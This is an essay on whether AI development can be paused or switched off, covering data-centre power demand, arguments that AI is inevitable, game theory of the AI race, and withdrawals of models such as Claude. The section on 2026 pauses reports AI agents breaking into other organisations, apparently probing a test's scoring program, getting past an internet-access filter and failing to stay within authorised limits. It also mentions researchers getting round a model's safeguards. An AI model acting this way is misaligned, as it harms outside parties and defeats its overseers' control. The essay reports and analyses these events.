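In April 2025 President Trump signed an order on grid reliability that cited growing demand from AI data centres, among other things, and told officials to use emergency powers more readily. The next month the Energy Department ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close, and it has since renewed the order. Federal officials treated a possible shortage as a reason the plant had to keep running, but the head of Michigan's utility commission said the state had no energy emergency and thought it already had enough power.

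Old nuclear plants have also become attractive again. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that Microsoft will take power from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner plans to restart a reactor that closed in 2019 because it was losing money, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. The federal government is lending the owner $1 billion for the work. Nobody needed the reactor enough to keep it open in 2019, and the owner plans to restart it now because Microsoft offered to pay for its output for twenty years.

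In July 2025 Trump also ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them. Texas had already offered data centres tax breaks, which have grown to more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Because Texas gave up so much tax to attract data centres, it is partly responsible for their demand for electricity.

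### Places that said no

On 3 August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, halted new data-centre connections until officials had audited the projects in the queue. He had called the state the epicentre of AI less than a year earlier. Analysts at BNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

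The order did not cover sites with their own power, so a developer could avoid it by installing gas turbines. In September, Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for data-centre projects. Campaigners found that within days the agency had sent preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects, though Abbott's office said the agency had approved no permits. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before officials had published the audit, and the first permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

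Other places have refused for longer or on different grounds. New York began a year-long statewide halt in July 2026. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that would have needed a great deal of water. Its developer still went ahead with plans for the same site, outside the city limits, but with a cooling system that uses far less water, which showed that the original demand came from a choice of design.

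A technology's dependence on a resource also gives bargaining power to anyone who can withhold that resource. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that, before the pause, the Texas utility commission asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Once connection to the grid depended on an answer, the grid operator got responses from 93% of 465 projects (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-centre approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. She takes office in January 2027.

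## Do claims that AI is inevitable make the AI race harder to stop?

When Texas stopped connecting data centres in August 2026, a developer could still build in another state. People often argue similarly that if one company or country stops developing AI, another will carry on, so stopping would achieve nothing. They may be right about the competition, but their belief may also help to keep it going, because a company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop.

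### What developers have said

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Lockwood's website quotes another passage, in which Amodei says that behind the public's changing moods there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI listed the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" and wrote that the path to the next age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will".

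Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Altman's essay with "Machines of Loving Grace", which Amodei published a few weeks after it, and finds four moves in both:

- The writer plays down any claim to be a prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
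- The writer presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
- The writer admits that there are risks and quickly returns to the benefits.
- The writer makes the company seem necessary without discussing its business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett worries that decisions by particular companies and investors come to look like something nobody chose. Readers may then find it hard to imagine AI developing more slowly or under someone else's control.

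This reading fits Altman's essay fairly well, although he includes human will among the things that pave the way. It fits Amodei's less well. In the passage Barkett relies on, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner. That is a hedged claim about politics, and Amodei's 2026 essay is much more direct about AI itself. Barkett also acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

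Amodei is pessimistic about restraint because of the trillions of dollars at stake in AI, which Quartz reports he calls a "trap". Other people can examine this claim about incentives. He is less helpful when he writes as if AI set its own pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Legislatures are slow, but AI moves quickly partly because companies like his have decided to spend so much on it.

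Critics of the industry often talk the same way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) objects that even Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich, describes AI as an outside force acting on Americans. The article quotes an essay from about 25 years ago in which Winner says that nearly everyone outside his academic field believes people must scramble to keep up with technical changes that are "beyond deliberation and judgement". This belief is close to the voluntary determinism he described in 1977.

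Some AI enthusiasts implicitly reject the idea that the pace of development is inevitable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) describes effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that promotes fast and unconstrained development. Its supporters would have little reason to campaign if they thought the pace was settled.

### When a prediction makes itself true

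Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can pay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the description true. Predictions in astronomy don't work this way, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

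Another of Merton's examples is closer to the AI race. Two countries believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's moves as offensive and its own as defensive, both build up weapons, and their preparations help cause the war.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. If the main AI developers would have carried on whatever anyone said, then the claim that AI is inevitable was true from the start and doesn't fit the definition. A critic who calls the claim self-fulfilling therefore has to show that at least one important developer would have stopped if it had expected the others to stop too.

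Merton had evidence of this kind for his main subject, racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. Because the unions shut them out of so many jobs, thousands of Black workers took jobs that employers offered during strikes. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. No such comparison exists for AI, since the leading developers have not all stopped at the same time.

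A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". Amodei's essay was a warning, and a voter who reads that AI will inevitably cause upheaval may decide to support stricter laws. Claims that AI is inevitable could therefore slow the race as well as speed it up, and we don't know which effect is larger.

*Technology and Society* offers the atomic bomb as a precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The letter helped start the work that became the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

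This shows that a country can race against a rival that has hardly started. It was not quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the American project did not cause Germany to race. The Americans had good reason to be afraid, since they could not see what German physicists were doing. AI developers also keep much of their work secret.

Forecasts can also help keep a technology on schedule. Lockwood compares Amodei's smooth curve with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and says people have reinterpreted both so that they continue to hold. Chipmakers also helped sustain Moore's law by publishing shared roadmaps, from the 1990s, of what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve. A supplier had reason to meet the date because it expected everyone else to. Barkett cites research suggesting that promises about a technology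 attract money and skilled people, which makes the promises easier to keep. AI forecasts may work this way when investors use them to decide how many data centres to pay for.

### When talk can start a race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back or continue. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. It covers two situations, which game theorists call an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

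| Game | This developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Continue | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Continue | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival continues. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average and continuing is always worth 2, so holding back is better when p is below one half. If each developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will continue, holding back is worth 2.4 and both hold back. If a widely read essay persuades them that the chance is 60%, holding back is worth only 1.6 and both continue. Each can then conclude that the essay was right, although its prediction came true because they believed it, as in Merton's example of a bank run.

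In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains most by continuing while its rival holds back. If p is the probability that the rival continues, continuing is worth 5 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 5 − 3p, and holding back is worth 4 − 4p. Continuing is always better, by 1 + p. Both developers therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both held back. Claims that AI is inevitable make no difference to them, because each would continue even if it knew the other would stop.

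But claims that AI is inevitable might still influence a government, which could change the payoffs by law. A penalty of 1.5 for continuing would turn this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, since continuing against a restrained rival would then be worth 3.5 instead of 5. A penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Legislators who believe that nobody can stop AI have little reason to pass such a law.

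Developers also face this choice more than once, so they can respond to each other. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and continues for good if the other ever breaks the arrangement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that breaks it gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If d is the chance that there will be another round, keeping to the arrangement pays when

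4 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d ÷ (1 − d)

which means when d is at least one third. Now suppose that getting ahead once is worth 20 instead of 5, because the winner gains a lead that nobody can close. Then d has to be at least eight ninths.

A forecast can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma if it persuades developers that the race will end soon or that the prize is enormous. In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that AI may be only a year or two from building its own next generation. He may be right, and he may have intended it as a warning, but a rival who believes him has less reason to be patient. Mutual restraint also works only if each developer can tell whether the other has stopped.

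### Dafoe's argument from competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks competition pushes societies to adopt useful technologies whatever people believe or want. He made this argument in a 2015 article and again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. Dafoe agrees that technology does not force anyone, but answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Over a long enough period, most surviving societies will have adopted the technology, even if many of their members disliked it. This can happen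 even if nobody believes it is inevitable.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the country largely cut itself off and, as he tells it, forgot how to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the American navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates the loss of guns, since the historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers kept many of them to protect their crops from animals. But this doesn't undermine his main point that Japan could keep its old way of life only until a stronger country decided to interfere.

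Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that modern governments speed up the adoption of new technology because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. But most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so this fear explains the spread of inventions better than their creation. A government that would quickly copy a rival's AI might still prefer that neither of them build it first.

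Dafoe's theory is the best reason to think that the AI race is more than talk. But it is harder to apply to a few years than to several centuries, because wars are rare and most companies change course before they go bankrupt. Dafoe answers that people anticipate competition and adapt in advance, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for an aeroplane to crash. He concedes that one could then equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness was driving them. Merton's argument can also apply here, because people who act on beliefs about their rivals can be wrong, as the Americans were about Germany.

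Countries that refuse a technology do not always lose out to competitors. For example, no country has suffered an obvious defeat for holding back geoengineering. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks that fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences politics.

He also responds to critics who say that people lose their sense of agency when they hear that advanced AI is coming whatever they do. He argues that campaigners need to know accurately what they can change, or they will waste effort on changes that the system will fully counteract. This is sensible advice, but in an assurance game the campaigners who misjudge what they can change are those who give up too early.

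### Which game are developers and states playing?

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge from the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Given the concern for safety among Anthropic's founders, this retreat supports Dafoe's view that competition weakens good intentions.

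A company with a long lead can stop for a while and still be ahead, so holding back alone is worth more to it than the 0 in the table. If that outcome were worth 3, a developer in the assurance game would do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. A race is harder to stop when the companies are nearly level, and several AI developers have been releasing models of similar ability.

The temptation to get ahead may be greater for states, since a military advantage could be hard to reverse. American officials and companies regularly cite China as a reason not to slow down. In September 2026, the day after his government announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Both governments evidently want to avoid some dangers together, but the channel doesn't require either of them to give up a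 lead.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it classes as critical.

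OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to different incidents, in which agents probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

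Other companies also paused or delayed some work. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

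So a single developer can stop, at least partly and for a few weeks, and can decide not to release a model it had planned to sell. OpenAI did this while its rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident of 20 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In either game, given the numbers in the table, a developer that was sure its rival would continue would have continued too.

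The most likely explanation is that the incidents made it riskier for the companies to carry on as before. After the attack on Hugging Face, doing so could have led to another break-in, lawsuits or tougher laws, and a senator opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. The companies also gave up much less by pausing than they would have by leaving the race. A company that loses two weeks of some kinds of training can probably catch up, and one that keeps an unreliable agent off the market may save itself money. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory, because competition gives companies no reason to sell a product that attacks other people's computers.

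The pauses provide little evidence about the effect of inevitability claims. In each case where the trigger is known, the company was reacting to its own models' behaviour, not to a new belief about its rivals. The pauses also don't show whether the industry could stop together. To find out, we would need to see what a developer does when it is confident that the others have stopped. If it holds back too, the companies are in an assurance game and reassurance could end the race. If it uses the time to pull ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and someone would have to change the rewards.

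On 12 September Amodei, who had called the transition inevitable in January, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In both games each developer does better if they all hold back than if they all continue, so their agreement doesn't show which game they are in. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge requires a company to slow down when its rival does.

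## Can a deeply embedded system be switched off?

When a developer pauses training for a few weeks, as OpenAI did, its customers keep the models they already use. Withdrawing those models is a bigger step, because people may have arranged their work around them.

Winner calls the breakdown that people fear in such cases "apraxia", a medical term for the inability to make coordinated movements. It occurs when one significant link in a technical system fails and the whole system stops or falls into chaos. He gives the example of the blackout of November 1965. A safety relay in Ontario cut off a busy power line, the electricity shifted to neighbouring lines, and their relays cut them off too. Within minutes about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States had no power, some of them for 13 hours.

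Winner's other example is the energy crisis of 1973, when Arab states cut their oil exports. It fits less well, since Americans queued for petrol and drove more slowly but most things kept running. His definition is also nearly circular, because we may not learn that a link was significant until it fails.

The idea comes from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote that each advance in specialisation left the industrial system less able to tolerate a fault at an important point. He mainly blamed owners and financiers, whose ordinary business methods he called sabotage, and warned that the system might become so delicately balanced that even the usual amount of sabotage would bring it down. But engineers can add slack to a system. After a blackout in 1965, American utilities set up a council to make their grids more reliable, although another blackout hit about 50 million people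 in 2003.

Winner is most interested in the political effect of apraxia. People already treat the needs of a system they depend on as moral duties, and fear of a breakdown makes any outsider who interferes with it look malicious. He compares apraxia to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, the war of all against all that people will accept almost any government to avoid. As a result, critics of a technology find it very hard to propose an alternative.

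### Five reasons

People who call a system too embedded to remove may mean any of five things:

- Other things that depend on it would stop working.
- Nothing else can do its job.
- People have forgotten how to do the job themselves, or never learned.
- The cost of stopping would fall on people who had no say in adopting it.
- Nobody has the authority to order a stop.

These need different remedies. Practice helps with lost skills, for instance, but does nothing about missing authority.

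The first reason is the closest to apraxia, and a software failure in July 2024 illustrates it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made its program try to read a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which affected passengers who had mostly, in all probability, never heard of CrowdStrike.

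The CrowdStrike failure caused damage more because it was sudden than because customers had no alternatives. If the company had announced that it would close in six months, its customers could have moved to a competitor and flights would have continued.

Most people's use of AI is less exposed than this. If a chatbot fails, a lawyer who uses it to draft letters still has a working computer and can write them herself. The risk grows when a company lets AI run a step that the rest of its work depends on.

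### Switching off one model

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government, without notice, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script received a friendly answer just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and, at 6:59, an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

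Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Fable had been available for only three days before the order, so few people can have come to depend on it, and the obvious substitute for most users was whatever they had used the week before. The case is more informative about authority than about dependence, because a single government order took a product away from users worldwide on the same day, including many who could not vote in American elections.

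The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic says it later tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and a Chinese one, Kimi K2.7, and they found the same weaknesses. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the ban removed little of the danger described in the report, because anyone could do the same thing with a model that was still on sale. Switching off a model is easy when it has close substitutes, but it may achieve very little because people can use those instead.

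### Switching off one provider

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month. Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses public records from GitHub, the code-sharing site, to examine how the ban affected their work. It compares the activity of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. If activity changed in Italy but not in the other three countries, the ban was the likely cause.

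Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky think novices had been losing time on wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

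The paper's April 2023 version reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two days. The 2024 version replaces it, so the larger figure is no longer good evidence of dependence.

Neither version provides much evidence about programmers now. ChatGPT was four months old at the time and made far more mistakes than current models. There were also many ways around the ban. GitHub's own coding assistant still worked, as did Claude and Google's Bard, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one product for a few days when people could easily find another.

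The American government's break with Anthropic is a harder test, because it lasted longer and involved systems built around Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). But he gave the Pentagon six months to do so, because it had already built the technology into military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

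Civilian agencies found it fairly easy to stop using Claude. FedScoop reports that they had used it for tasks such as writing reports, coding and summarising documents. The State, Treasury and Health departments said they had stopped by the following Monday, and officials switched to rivals such as OpenAI (Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, 2026).

The Pentagon took longer. Maven, its main platform for organising intelligence, used prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to The Jerusalem Post. A new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so somebody has to test each prompt and often rewrite it. The deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that all of Maven's had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026,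 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). More than seven months after the order, the department announced that it had completely stopped using Anthropic's tools. But several people told the BBC that it had still been using Claude the week before that announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). These accounts conflict. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and some of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

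Michael also said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, drew the opposite lesson from the delay, that such tools "are not just plug and play". Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes on a home computer with a personal Claude subscription. That official mostly blamed the government's software, which could not run agents or connect to email, so the gap does not measure how much better Claude is than its replacements.

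The dispute also bears on Winner's claim about malice. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term federal rules define by the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier restrict "a critical capability" and endanger troops (Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026)). This is close to what Winner describes, except that Anthropic was the expert on its own model and had stated its restrictions openly. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found no sign that the government had grounds to expect sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label two to one, accepting that Claude's restrictions might make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic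 as supply chain risk* (2026)). Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but the government's authority to impose the wider restrictions is still in doubt.

Despite fears of a breakdown, officials who called Claude critical still chose to remove it during a war rather than accept Anthropic's terms. They could do so because other companies were willing to supply a replacement.

### Does the skill come back?

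The Pentagon's staff moved from one AI model to another, so they never had to work without AI. Medicine has better evidence on whether people lose a skill when software takes over part of it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI program can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program. They compared only examinations that doctors did without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The centres were still using the program on other patients, so the fall does not show the effect of withdrawing AI, although some news readers may have thought it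 did. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so doctors may have examined a different mix of patients without AI once they had the choice. The season or some other change at the centres might also explain part of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the program away in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

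| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than before the AI was introduced. This is reassuring, but the study is small. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage. The program had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to start relying on it.

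A doctor who uses such a program still moves the camera and watches the screen. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a whole report practises much less of the original skill, so the Norwegian result may not carry over. The Turkish pupils did worse in an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot, so people who are still learning a skill may be at risk. But most adults who now use AI at work learned their jobs before ChatGPT existed. Lost skill is therefore a weak reason for keeping AI today, but it will become a stronger one as more people learn their jobs with AI from the start.

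### Are rival providers enough?

A good objection to treating AI as another power grid is that an AI customer can open an account with a second company in minutes, while a household usually has one set of wires and cannot connect to another grid when the power fails. Military Times reports that Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, expected the ban on Claude to have little effect because the company did not depend on any single supplier of language models. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, whichever company made it.

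Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so a grid operator can replace one power station's output with another's without asking customers to change their appliances. Because AI models differ, an organisation that wants to switch quickly has to keep testing its work on a second model before it needs one.

Rivals also help only when they do not fail together. Suppose that each of three AI companies is out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, for unrelated reasons. All three would be down at once for

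0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = about half a minute a year

If all three AI companies rent computers from the same cloud company, and it fails 0.1% of the time, that adds almost nine hours of downtime a year. A fourth AI company that rented from the same cloud company would not reduce that downtime.

Whether a system can be switched off also depends on how much spare capacity its competitors have. If three companies of equal size each use 80% of their computers and one closes, the other two face demand equal to 120% of their capacity, and one request in six goes unanswered. Such a shortage is realistic. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says that Anthropic had planned to drop Fable from its subscriptions because the company was short of computing power. He thinks it kept Fable in some of them because customers would otherwise have left for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI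 might not have had room for all of them at once.

Even so, a shortage of this kind would be milder than the 1965 blackout. When a power line is overloaded, it disconnects itself and passes its load to the next one. An AI company can instead slow its service, or turn some users away and keep serving the rest.

### Switching off all advanced AI

None of these cases involved losing every advanced model at once. If that happened, people and older software would have to take over. Many tasks would take longer, and some would wait until an employer had hired or retrained someone. The software company whose AI reviewed 84% of proposed changes, for example, would have to find people to review the code or accept fewer changes. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace one provider with others that were ready to sell, so replacing all of them with people would presumably take much longer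 wherever reliance on AI was greatest.

Switching off an AI system would harm some people who never chose AI. A patient might wait longer for a scan result because a hospital had given part of the work to an AI system and had not kept enough staff to do it. That is a reason to give notice and to keep some services running during the change. It is a weaker reason never to switch the system off, since keeping it may also harm people who did not choose AI.

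The largest obstacle to a shutdown is that no government has authority over every AI developer. Washington could stop Fable everywhere because one American company ran it on computers it controlled. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so copies would stay on private computers after the developer had shut down its own. Larger models need expensive hardware, which would be easier to find and disconnect than a laptop.

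In 2025 the research organisation RAND considered an extreme case, in which governments try to stop a hostile AI that has escaped human control. It found that the global technical measures they could try might well fail and could do enormous damage themselves, partly because the networks such an AI would use also carry ordinary communications and trade. An agreed shutdown would be much easier, because developers would help turn off their own computers, and governments could exempt particular uses and give hospitals and utilities time to prepare. But it would need the consent of rival states as well as the companies, and anyone who kept a capable model running would gain an advantage over everyone who complied.

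## Can claims about these mechanisms be tested?

Nobody has tried to switch off all advanced AI, so any account of what would follow is partly guesswork. Winner also left his own theory untested, though he thought it could be tested. In chapter 6 he suggests measuring how much of the American federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, fits the tool-use model and how much fits his theory, but says that such tests are not his present purpose. A few pages later he writes that his conception of technocracy "could certainly be tested", but again doesn't test it.

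The budget test is hard to apply. Suppose Congress spends $50 billion on repairing motorways. Drivers want to get to work, which fits the tool-use model, but they depend on motorways because towns grew up around them, which fits Winner's theory. Nobody could divide the money between the two explanations from the budget alone. Someone would have to judge whether Congress would still have spent it if drivers had another good way to travel.

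Public debates may not help much with that judgement. While Winner was writing, news broke that the aircraft maker Lockheed had bribed officials in Japan and the Netherlands with millions of dollars. He remarks that anyone listening to the earlier debates would have thought those countries were freely choosing the planes they wanted. A serious test therefore needs private records as well as public statements.

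### What could prove each claim wrong?

The claim that a device needs its conditions cannot be refuted, because anything a machine can run without is not one of its conditions. But a specific version, such as "this data centre needs a new gas plant", can easily be false.

One clear case is enough to prove that reverse adaptation sometimes happens. Winner does not claim that it always happens, so critics cannot refute him by finding organisations that kept their original goals, however many they find.

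Winner's hypothesis that reverse adaptation will become more important as large systems spread is easier to refute. Suppose researchers found that goals had shifted to suit existing systems in 30% of major spending decisions in both the 1950s and the 2020s. If large systems had spread in the meantime, the hypothesis would have failed. A longer list of recent examples would not change that, because there are also more decisions to choose from.

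Evidence could also refute his claim that anyone in control will be forced to take "approximately the same steps". But before looking at any cases, a researcher would have to decide how much two sets of steps can differ and still count as approximately the same.

Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, complains that Ellul's approach seems to explain so much that it explains nothing. Winner made a similar complaint about Ellul, but his own five patterns are open to the same objection. An organisation that achieves its goal and looks for another fits one pattern, and an organisation that stops growing and announces a crisis fits another. To make the theory testable, its supporters need to say what would not fit the patterns. An organisation that finished its job and closed, or that shrank when demand fell, would be a good candidate.

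### Laws, norms and surprises

*Is Technology an Autonomous Process?* (Buzzoni, 2020) sets out three meanings of technological determinism that the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished in 1994.

| Bimber's sense | What it claims | Closest claim in Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological (law-like) | Technologies tend to develop a life of their own, and people cannot guide them much | Anyone in power must take roughly the same steps |
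| Normative | People let efficiency or productivity replace debate about values | Reverse adaptation |
| Unintended consequences | Technical change has effects that nobody anticipated | Drift |

The usual example of the law-like sense is *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967), which takes up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the essay collection that includes his chapter, Bimber thinks only this sense deserves the name "technological determinism". He also thinks that a theory of history that met its standard would be implausible. The normative sense depends on people's values, which they can change. Unintended consequences also follow from new laws and wars, and an effect that surprised people was not necessarily inevitable.

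Buzzoni places Winner's account under unintended consequences and credits him with first applying that idea to technology, but Winner was discussing an existing literature on side effects. The category also covers only drift, not reverse adaptation or the technological imperative. Winner's claim about people in power is the closest he comes to a law, but it applies only to societies that already depend on large systems, and it is not a claim that a machine such as the steam-mill produces capitalists.

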